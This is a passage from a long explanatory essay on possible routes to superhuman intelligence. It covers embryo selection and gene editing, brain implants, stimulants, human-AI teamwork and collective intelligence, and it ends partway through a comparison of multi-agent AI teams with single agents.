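The three columns roughly match three estimates from the literature. The first matches a 2019 paper in *Cell*, where Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting from five embryos would gain about 2.5 points and selecting from ten would gain about 3. The formula gives the same results if a score explains about 4%. The middle column uses Nucleus's claim for its newest score. The last matches the assumption in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), where Carl Shulman and Bostrom anticipated much better predictors. They concluded that embryo selection alone would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next fifty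 years, although larger ones could build up over generations.

Gusev argues against the technique in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. According to a large sibling study, common variants could explain 14% of the differences in IQ scores within families, and he treats this as the upper limit for any polygenic score of this type. At that limit, selecting from ten embryos would gain about 6 points. He compares this with the typical change of 8 points when a person retakes a test a month later. He also points out that ten healthy embryos is an optimistic number.

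Nucleus's 19% can be higher than Gusev's ceiling without contradicting it, because the two figures measure different things. Gusev's is about test results, whereas Nucleus adjusts for the test's unreliability to estimate underlying ability. The UK Biobank's reasoning test has only 13 questions and a reliability of about 0.61. If Nucleus used a similar value, 19% of ability corresponds to about 12% of test results, which is below Gusev's ceiling. So Gusev and the companies disagree less about the size of the average gain than about whether it is worth having.

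In practice the gain is smaller because the best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant, or may be miscarried. Branwen modelled these losses for two groups of real IVF patients. Using the best genetic score available in 2016, he expected gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points, compared with a theoretical gain of about 3 points from ten embryos. Scaling those results to the accuracy Nucleus claims gives roughly 1 to 1.6 points.

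### What the companies claim and what they may sell

Nucleus released its newest set of scores, Vitruvian, in September 2026. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that the intelligence score could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's white paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest and the lowest of ten embryos. But few parents would have picked the lowest embryo without the score, and the white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points, which matches the formula. These figures come from the company that makes the score, which tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry.

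A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's watchdog, had recommended that Nucleus change its advertising. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the NAD found the marketing overstated how accurately the company could predict disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. The NAD also found that Nucleus had not shown its IQ score could reliably identify the most intelligent of several embryos. The company announced an appeal, and Freedom Bunker could find no ruling by early November.

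The watchdog's objection is compatible with an average gain of 7 points. If a score explains 19% of the differences in IQ between siblings, the top-scoring embryo out of ten will have the highest IQ only about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth of the time for an embryo picked at random.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main American professional body for fertility doctors, went further in December 2025. Its ethics and practice committees called screening embryos with polygenic scores a "nascent and unproven technology" and said doctors should not yet use it. Companies can still sell it in the United States. Live Science (2026) names Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as sellers, though not all of them score intelligence. One customer told CBS News (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*) that she paid Nucleus about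 $10,000, mainly in the hope of having a healthy baby.

The companies also question one another's science. When Herasight launched in 2025, claiming a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, it accused Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Nucleus offers only some of its services in Britain and India, where stricter laws forbid parents to select embryos for certain characteristics, according to the Wikipedia article *Nucleus Genomics*.

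### Eggs from ordinary cells

The number of eggs a woman can safely give limits how many embryos a couple can choose from. Researchers might overcome this limit by turning skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into eggs. Japanese scientists have already bred healthy mice from eggs that they grew from stem cells. Nobody had done the same in humans by the end of 2025. A team at Oregon Health & Science University came closest that year, when it moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard about half of the transferred chromosomes. Roughly 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

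Having hundreds or thousands of eggs would help, but with diminishing returns. In the table, going from ten embryos to a thousand only about doubles the gain, from 7 points to 15. At the $200 per embryo that Branwen used, testing a thousand would cost $200,000. He also expects losses in IVF to matter less with more embryos, because the second-best and third-best would be almost as good as the best.

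Choosing individual chromosomes instead of whole embryos would be more efficient. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, and in any embryo the better and worse ones mostly cancel out. If all chromosomes mattered equally and never exchanged pieces, taking the better one from every pair in both parents would give an expected gain of about 25 points at Nucleus's claimed accuracy. That is more than three times the gain from choosing among ten embryos, because the laboratory would be choosing among 2⁴⁶ combinations. Branwen similarly estimates a gain of about two standard deviations, or 30 points, but he knows of no way to read the DNA of a sperm or an egg without destroying it.

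### Many generations in a dish

Repeated selection, or iterated embryo selection, could in theory go much further. A laboratory would turn cells from several donors into eggs and sperm, make embryos, and select those with the highest scores. It would then take stem cells from the selected embryos, turn those into new eggs and sperm, and repeat the process. Only embryos from the last generation would be implanted and become children. This would fit many generations into less time than one child takes to grow up. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes the technique as a possible path to superintelligence.

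If each round of choosing one embryo in ten added 7 points, ten rounds would add 70. Shulman and Bostrom, who assumed a better predictor, gave an upper limit of 130 points for ten rounds but expected diminishing returns to make the actual gain smaller. Gains shrink because selection uses up the genetic variation it depends on. Each round also reshuffles the DNA, which can separate markers from the helpful variants they used to sit next to and make the score less accurate.

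Nobody has completed a full round with human cells, because it requires reliable eggs and sperm made from stem cells. An older version of the EA Forum entry gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from such cells. Repeated selection would come later, because one healthy baby would not prove that the process works ten times in a row. Branwen guessed in 2016 that repeated selection was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Demand is also uncertain. In surveys, 13% to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, although Shulman and Bostrom note that IVF was about as unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

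### Editing and writing DNA

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain doesn't depend on how many embryos the parents have. But each variant has only a small effect. Suppose 10,000 variants affect IQ equally, each with a helpful and an unhelpful version that are equally common. People carry two copies of each, so the average person has 10,000 helpful copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 71. If these variants explain half of the variance in IQ, a difference of 71 helpful copies changes IQ by 10.6 points, or about 0.15 points per copy. Changing 100 unhelpful copies to helpful ones would then add about 15 points.

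To raise intelligence by editing genes, scientists would first have to know which variants affect it. A polygenic score can predict well using a variant that is only near one that affects intelligence, because nearby stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, but editing that variant would have no effect. Every cut also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere, and the risk grows with the number of edits.

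The only well-documented births from edited human embryos followed an attempt to change a single gene. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls in whom he had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. The edits didn't match the natural variant he was trying to copy. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Britain and China prohibit the implantation of edited embryos. In the United States, Congress used a spending law in 2015 to stop the drug regulator from considering clinical trials that involve such embryos, and it has repeatedly renewed the restriction. Start-ups such as Preventive and Manhattan Genomics began working on embryo editing in 2025, but said they wanted to prevent disease.

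A laboratory could build a whole genome from scratch with every preferred variant in place, rather than editing variants one at a time. Branwen estimated that this would cost around $1 billion and take more than 15 years. He also considered cloning a very gifted person. This would need no polygenic score, but a clone would on average be less exceptional than the donor.

### Predictions beyond the human range

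In the same imaginary case of 10,000 variants, a person with every helpful copy would have 10,000 more of them than average. That is 141 standard deviations above average, and at 0.15 points a copy it implies an IQ of about 1,600. Some people expect enormous gains because so much of this variation is unused. Even someone three standard deviations above average would carry only about 210 extra copies. But the IQ figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up far outside the range researchers have observed. A variant that helps by making neurons slightly more excitable might cause seizures in combination with a thousand others that do the same.

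Animal breeding gives some reason to think that the effects can add up for a long time. A modern meat chicken weighs over four times as much at eight weeks as a breed from the 1950s did, but these birds also suffer from leg and heart problems. Breeders could see such problems and select against them because every generation grew up. In repeated selection, ten generations would pass in a dish before a child was born, so any health problems would first be noticed in that child.

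One variant can also affect several traits. Herasight looked for harmful side effects in about 5,900 American children and mostly found the opposite. Higher scores were associated with fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder and no significant increase in autistic traits. That is reassuring for a gain of 7 points, but we can't infer from it what would happen with a gain of 100.

A parent's genes can affect a child through the home the parent provides, even when the child doesn't inherit them. Gusev points to a UK Biobank study that found a correlation of −0.59 between this indirect effect on IQ and the variants' direct effect, although one would expect the two to be positively correlated. The study suggested that unrepresentative volunteers could be the cause, but a simulation of strong bias produced a correlation of only −0.26. Gusev thinks researchers don't yet understand what the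 scores measure, and he doesn't conclude that the same genes have opposite effects in parents and children. Relying on the scores through ten rounds of selection would be much riskier than using them once.

### More geniuses, or something beyond them?

Choosing among embryos cannot produce superhuman intelligence. If a couple's children would have an average IQ of 120, selecting the best of ten embryos would raise the average to 127, a score common among university students. Selection could, however, increase the number of people with very high scores. If an entire population gained 7 points, about four times as many people would score above 145, and nearly seven times as many above 160. But if only one child in fifty came from selected embryos, the number above 160 would rise by 11%.

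Choosing chromosomes, or making a hundred edits, could give the children of gifted parents an IQ of 145 or more. They would resemble the people who already work in the best physics departments. Bostrom's definition requires much more. On a normal curve, about eight of the eight billion people alive would score above 190, so a superhuman person would need to score well above that, insofar as the scale is still meaningful at that level.

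Genetics could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence only through repeated selection, very extensive editing or a synthetic genome, and nobody has shown that any of these methods works in people. In theory, adding 100 points to the expected IQ of a child of gifted parents would be enough. But nobody knows whether a brain built from human genetic variants can work that well and stay healthy. The additive model can't answer this because it would predict success either way.

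### The twenty-year wait

Even a successful method would take decades to produce researchers. An embryo selected today would be born in 2027 and probably start doing research around 2050. If laboratories could make reliable human eggs and sperm by 2035, and ten rounds of selection took six months each, the first children would be born around 2041 and start doing research in the 2060s. By comparison, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is 2028.

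Genetically enhanced scientists might find better ways to enhance intelligence, but each round of this feedback loop would take a generation, much longer than in AI research.

In a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, the economist Robin Hanson argued more generally that, whatever the method, improvements in intelligence will become increasingly hard to find once people have used up the easy ones. This clearly holds for embryo selection, where it takes a thousand embryos to double the gain from ten. The argument is less convincing for repeated selection, because each round renews some of the variation, and the 10,000-variant example suggests that the supply would last a long time. The likelier obstacles to repeated selection are safety and the difficulty of getting human cells through the process at all.

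Tsvi Benson-Tilsen leads the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes these technologies. He wants to pursue them because he thinks making a superhuman AI safe may be too difficult for today's researchers. He argues that many people well above the present human range of intelligence would have a better chance of solving the problem, or of recognising that nobody should build such an AI yet. They would also be human, so there is less reason to fear that their values would be alien to ours. He accepts that smarter people could also speed up dangerous AI research.

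Benson-Tilsen's plan only helps if there is enough time, which there could be if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it for several decades. He is less sure than many AI researchers that superhuman AI is close, and on that view it makes sense to start early on something that takes thirty or forty years. But if AI companies come close to their own targets, superhuman AI will arrive while the first of these children are still at school.

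## Could implants, drugs or computer tools make a person superhuman?

Choosing or editing embryos can't enhance people who are already alive, so making an adult superhuman would require improving their brain or connecting it to something outside itself. Vinge expected interfaces between people and computers to become close enough to make their users superhuman, and he thought this would be easier than building a mind from scratch. Surgeons can now implant electrodes that let paralysed people write by trying to speak, and many healthy people work with AI through an ordinary screen.

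### How an implant turns attempted speech into text

A brain-computer interface can read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both. Reading means recording the activity of neurons and working out what the person is trying to do. Writing means stimulating neurons so that the person perceives or does something. Cochlear implants, for example, have long let deaf people hear by stimulating the auditory nerve. Most recent advances have been in reading.

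Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe an unusually well-documented case. Their patient is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles, who could no longer speak clearly. The system works in five steps:

1. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles used in speech.
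2. When he tries to talk, each electrode picks up electrical spikes from nearby neurons, and a computer summarises them every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network estimates which of the 39 sounds of American English he is attempting.
4. Language models look for the likeliest sequence of words, using a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them out.

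The electrodes mostly pick up commands to the lips, tongue and jaw. The system doesn't detect ideas he hasn't tried to put into words. It needs little computing power for an AI system, since one consumer graphics card trained the network in a day or so. Faster chips would mainly shrink the equipment, which now fills a cart.

### What patients can do with one

The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, compared with about six using a head-controlled mouse. He rated 92% of his sentences at least mostly correct, although only 53% came out exactly right without correction. When Card and colleagues asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, accuracy exceeded 99% at 31 words a minute but fell to 96.5% at 50.

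Other systems have reached similar speeds. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists earlier records of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, and 62 words a minute with the larger vocabulary. In another trial, two paralysed people typed at up to 22 words a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

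Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, reports 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate, but that result comes from one participant's first week, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). The company had implanted its device in 21 people by January 2026, and no health authority had approved it for general use by late October, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*.

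Implants vary a lot in durability. More than 90% of the electrodes in the man with ALS still detected spikes after 19 months, and *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* mentions another patient who used an implant at home for about seven years. But Neuralink acknowledged that some electrode threads pulled out of its first patient's brain within weeks of his surgery in 2024, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. The company changed its methods afterwards and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

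### What the companies are aiming for

Neuralink's next target for speech is 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The company also wants to put implants in healthy people by 2030 so that they can communicate with chatbots faster than by speaking, according to a second-hand report in UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. It has tested a prototype in which a man with ALS imagines saying a command and the AI agent Grok then operates his computer for him. This could be very useful to someone who can't move, but the implant only carries the request, and a healthy person could type the same request.

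Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to reach many more neurons without placing implants in brain tissue. It raised $252 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it expects brain-computer interfaces to give people a natural way to interact with AI. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the founders explain that electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres and resolve details about a tenth of a millimetre wide. A cube a tenth of a millimetre wide would hold about 16 neurons at the density of the human brain sample that researchers have mapped. Merge hopes to make neurons' activity easier to detect by adding proteins to them.

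Most of this technology doesn't exist in a usable form. No current gene therapy could deliver the proteins widely enough across a human brain, and making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Merge is thinking "in decades rather than years" (Observer, *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink*, 2026). Investors are still funding the attempt. Bridge Neurotech, another ultrasound company, raised $13.5 million in October 2026 (Constantin, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, 2026).

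### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, gives a strong reason to doubt that the brain is much faster than the mouth and fingers. It estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Companies that want to enhance healthy people often assume that the mouth and fingers hold back a fast brain, in which case a direct connection could release far more thought.

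They based their calculation for typing on a very good typist, who manages 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They applied the same idea to people who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion who studied the cube for 5.5 seconds therefore took in about 12 bits a second. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that only differences that change the outcome count. Pressing a key harder, for example, adds no information if the same letter appears.

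Applying the typing rule to the speeds above gives a rough comparison:

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person typing on a phone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Man with ALS, average at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's best reported speech result | 75 | 6.3 |
| Very good typist | 120 | 10.0 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

Even if Neuralink reached its target, its users would communicate slightly more slowly than people talk. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured conversation directly, using a language model to estimate how predictable each word was, and found about 13 bits a second, almost the same as the rule gives.

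Not everyone accepts the figure of 10 bits a second. An earlier study of 17 languages put speech at about 39, though it made less allowance for how much a listener can guess from context. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes another objection, from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit may hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. They may well be right, in which case a better interface could give someone very fine control of a robotic arm, but it wouldn't necessarily help them do physics faster.

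Jiang raises the more serious difficulty that all these measurements come from people using their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that people never express. Nobody knows how large such a stream might be. But the first researchers to look for it should expect diminishing returns, because a person still has to choose and confirm what they mean. A decoder that picks up every word someone considered and rejected would produce more text without expressing more of what they wanted to say.

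### Would a wider channel make anyone cleverer?

Adding electrodes has so far increased speed less than one might expect. Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, says Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes gave its first patient about 4 to 10 bits a second, roughly what academic devices achieved with up to 256. The comparison is a little unfair because many of that patient's electrodes had stopped working, and some later participants have done better. Paradromics claims more than 200 bits a second for its own device, but that figure comes from preclinical tests of how much information the device could carry, not how much a person could usefully say.

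Faster output wouldn't necessarily mean better thinking. A very good typist could copy a 9,000-word scientific paper in 75 minutes, but the paper might have taken a year to produce because its author had to find something worth writing.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about input in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The eye can already send the brain about 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. A person reading 240 words a minute takes in only about 20 bits a second by the typing rule, roughly 500,000 times less than the eye can send. Reading is limited by how fast the person can understand the text, and an implant that delivered more data wouldn't speed that up. Bostrom concludes that a real improvement would require replacing most of what the brain does, which amounts to building an AI. A healthy person can get most of the benefit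 of an implant from a screen and a keyboard, without the risk of infection or bleeding.

He is also sceptical about downloading knowledge. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain stores knowledge in its own way. Jiang reaches the same conclusion about physical skills, because a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might help someone learn the piano sooner, but they would still need to practise. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to write into a brain.

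### Could a direct link add new abilities?

The best case for interfaces is that they might let people hold more in mind at once. People can hold only a few things in mind unaided, and paper helps with long multiplication because it holds the intermediate results. If an implant made a large external memory as easy to use as one's own, its user might consider twenty parts of a problem together and notice connections that nobody could find by looking the parts up one at a time. That would be closer to what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence than to a gain in speed.

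There is a little evidence that implants can help with memory. Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, recorded activity in the memory centres of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. They then stimulated the same areas with patterns modelled on each patient's own successful memories, and scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. However, the patients often had poor memories to begin with, and the implant helped their brains store what they had seen rather than adding memory capacity.

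The brain might learn to use a completely new component, much as people with cochlear implants learn to hear through crude electrical signals. Sumner Norman, another of Merge's founders, argues that restoring and enhancing abilities lie on a continuum, so devices that treat patients could eventually create new functions. R&D World reports that Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines and expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

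Nobody has shown that a healthy adult can learn to think with an added component, and the experiment would be hard to justify while the surgery remains dangerous. A version of Bostrom's objection also applies to such components. A passive memory store would leave all the reasoning to the brain, while a component that did the reasoning itself would be an AI, and would have to be superhuman to make a millionfold difference.

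### Stimulants

Drugs are easier to test and much less promising. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts et al., 2020) combined the results of placebo-controlled trials. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with larger gains of about 0.4 in recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no clear benefit. On an IQ scale, the average gains from methylphenidate and modafinil would be about 3 and 2 points, less than the 7 that Nucleus claims for choosing among ten embryos, and they last only until the drug wears off.

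Stimulants may even make people worse at hard problems. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 adults puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. On all three drugs, people tried harder and for longer but chose worse combinations. Those who had done best on the placebo tended to decline the most. A drug might still help a tired scientist work through the night, but the trials give no reason to think it could make someone superhuman.

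### People working with AI

People already use computer tools every day to enhance their thinking, without surgery or a prescription. Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of one person and one computer, and organisers later did something similar. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov describes a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine more deeply.

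That advantage didn't last, because chess programs kept improving until a human partner could add very little. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

Other kinds of work show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but on average the pair did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The pair usually beat both when the human was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding the human usually made the result worse than the AI's alone. Results looked more favourable for tasks that involved creating something than for decisions, although creative tasks supplied only about a tenth of the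 results. The systems in these experiments were far weaker than those of 2026, so the averages are now mostly of historical interest.

Suppose, for example, that an AI answers 90% of questions correctly, a person answers 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person could always tell which answer was right, the pair would score 97%. If she instead replaced a random fifth of the AI's answers with her own, they would score 86%. She improves the result only if she is right more often than the AI on the questions where she overrules it. If the AI improved to 99%, perfect judgement would add only 0.7 percentage points, while randomly replacing a fifth of its answers would lower the score by nearly 6.

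People can also struggle to get the right answer out of an AI. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave about 1,300 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group without them. They often left out important symptoms or ignored a correct suggestion, and a faster connection wouldn't have helped them know which symptoms mattered.

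Professionals don't automatically do well with AI either. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speed-up, but METR couldn't measure the effect reliably, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Neither trial tested the AI alone, so they provide little evidence of how much the programmers contributed.

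### Does the human part still matter?

For now, human involvement still improves on what AI can do alone in some kinds of work. Humans had to step in during more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, and human scientists rejected the results when Kirgis and colleagues let agents pursue open-ended research. A person can contribute a lot while communicating very little information. Ten bits are enough to choose one of about a thousand options, so someone who knows which project to pursue can direct a large amount of work with a few words.

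Pairing people with AI is the most plausible way for Vinge to have been right about intelligence amplification. As long as the two are good at different things, a well-organised pair can do work that neither could do alone, and it might reach a superhuman level in some fields before AI does by itself. But most of the improvement now comes from the AI. As it gets better at choosing projects and spotting its own mistakes, the human contribution will shrink, as it did in chess. Human review could also become the slowest part of the work, so a pair that checked everything might lose to an AI working without review.

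A person who simply accepted a superhuman AI's advice would get superhuman results, just as anyone with a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. That person might still decide what the AI should work on, which could matter a great deal for everyone else. But this depends on someone first building a superhuman AI, so human-AI pairs aren't an independent route to superhuman intelligence. An implant that expanded the brain's own ability to reason would be an independent route, but nobody has built one yet.

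## Could a group of people or machines be superhuman as a whole?

One person adds less to an AI as the AI improves, but Vinge's list of routes to superhuman intelligence also includes a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. Vinge wanted designers of group software to think of a team as a "combination organism". The team would have its own rules of order, so that members could contribute their expertise without their egos getting in the way.

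"Waking up" suggests the network becomes conscious. Bostrom's collective superintelligence only has to perform far better than anything that exists now. An organisation could do that without being conscious, and without any of its members understanding what the whole was doing.

### Are firms, markets and science already superhuman?

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam argues that corporations already have far more than human intelligence and use it to become more intelligent, yet none, including Intel, has done so at a runaway pace. He adds that the first AI smarter than a person would still be far less capable than the tens of thousands of people and machines that built it.

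Other groups can also do more than their individual members. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) mentions research institutions, which solve problems that no single scholar could, and financial markets, where prices combine information from many traders.

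A superhuman intellect must greatly exceed the best human in almost every domain, and large groups often don't. Intel is better than any individual at making processors, but in 1999 Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. A publisher can't produce a better novel than its best author could write by assigning a hundred employees to the job. Under Bostrom's definition, a collective superintelligence must far outperform today's organisations, so none of them qualifies.

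No firm has undergone runaway growth, but this is weak evidence about groups of machines, which can grow without hiring anyone. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can also communicate much faster than a firm's employees. If the agents are copies of one model, they may be less likely to work against each other, and a single coordinator could deal with all of them directly instead of through layers of managers.

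### Which work can a group share?

A group can easily divide a job whose parts are mostly independent, such as checking a thousand documents for errors. A proof that depends on combining two obscure facts is harder to divide, because if two mathematicians each know one of the facts, neither has any particular reason to mention it.

Coordination also takes time. Suppose everyone in a group spends 1% of their working hours keeping up with each colleague. Ten people then do the work of 9.1, and fifty do the work of 25.5. A hundred people do the work of only one, because each spends 99% of their time keeping up with the other ninety-nine. If the group reorganised so that nobody had to keep up with more than seven others, a thousand people could do the work of 930. This is why large organisations have departments and managers. The calculation leaves out the information lost when managers summarise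 their department's work for one another. That loss matters most for problems that someone has to understand as a whole.

Groups can also combine their members' judgements. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one person's answer, which could be a serious problem for a thousand copies of one AI.

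Voting can't produce an idea that none of the voters has had. Groups get such ideas by building on earlier work. Evans and colleagues cite the psychologist Michael Tomasello's "cultural ratchet", in which each generation inherits what earlier ones learned. Human brains have changed little since the invention of writing, but people can now do far more with them. That is the best evidence that organisation can increase intelligence while individual minds stay the same, although the increase took thousands of years.

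### Do human groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, tested whether the same is true of groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and planning a shopping trip, and then played checkers against a computer. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people finished with an architectural design problem.

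Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. In the first study, a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, and the next largest for 18%. The 43% overstates how much the tasks had in common, because with five tasks the largest factor would account for at least 20% even if they had nothing in common. The correlation between tasks averaged 0.28, which is enough to produce a figure of about 42%. Under a stricter method also used in the study, the factor explained 31%.

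A group's score on this factor correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers, compared with 0.18 for its members' average intelligence. On the design problem the two correlations were closer, at 0.28 and 0.18. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

Credé and Howardson (2017) re-analysed the data in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and argued that there wasn't enough evidence for a general factor. In the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé said that leadership, communication and decision-making skills, among other things, affect a team's performance. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

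Later reviews haven't settled the dispute. A 2021 meta-analysis by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others covered 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supported a general factor and found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' individual skills. But *g versus c*, another 2021 review, found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. *High-performing teams* cites studies in which members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed a dataset the same size as the meta-analysis's and favoured a model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning.

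The type of task may explain part of the disagreement, because the general factor seems to appear on well-structured tasks but not on open-ended ones. How groups communicate might matter too, though the evidence conflicts. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found the factor in groups that communicated only by text, but Barlow reports in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that it may be absent online.

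Even if the factor is real, it only compares groups with other groups. It doesn't show that the best group outperforms the best individual, let alone by a wide margin, and the largest groups covered by *g versus c* had only six members. The research suggests that some groups waste much of their members' ability. Better collaboration could therefore help, but the research gives no reason to expect it to make a human group superhuman.

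### What happens when AI agents work together?

AI agents are easier to study, because researchers can test the same model on the same task, both alone and in a team. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team that searches the web. A lead agent plans the research and usually starts three to five others, which search different parts of the subject at the same time. Each has its own working memory and sends a summary to the lead agent, which combines the summaries and decides whether to continue. A final agent then adds citations.

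On Anthropic's internal test, this team did 90.2% better than a single agent using the same model as the team's leader. When both were asked to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

But the team also used far more computing power. Anthropic found that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. In a separate test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens. Anthropic also warned that teams are less suited to most programming, because the parts of a program depend on one another.

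In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to give teams and single agents the same total computing budget, to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. The teams took four forms: agents that worked separately, agents with a leader, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The table gives average success rates.

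| Task | One agent | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

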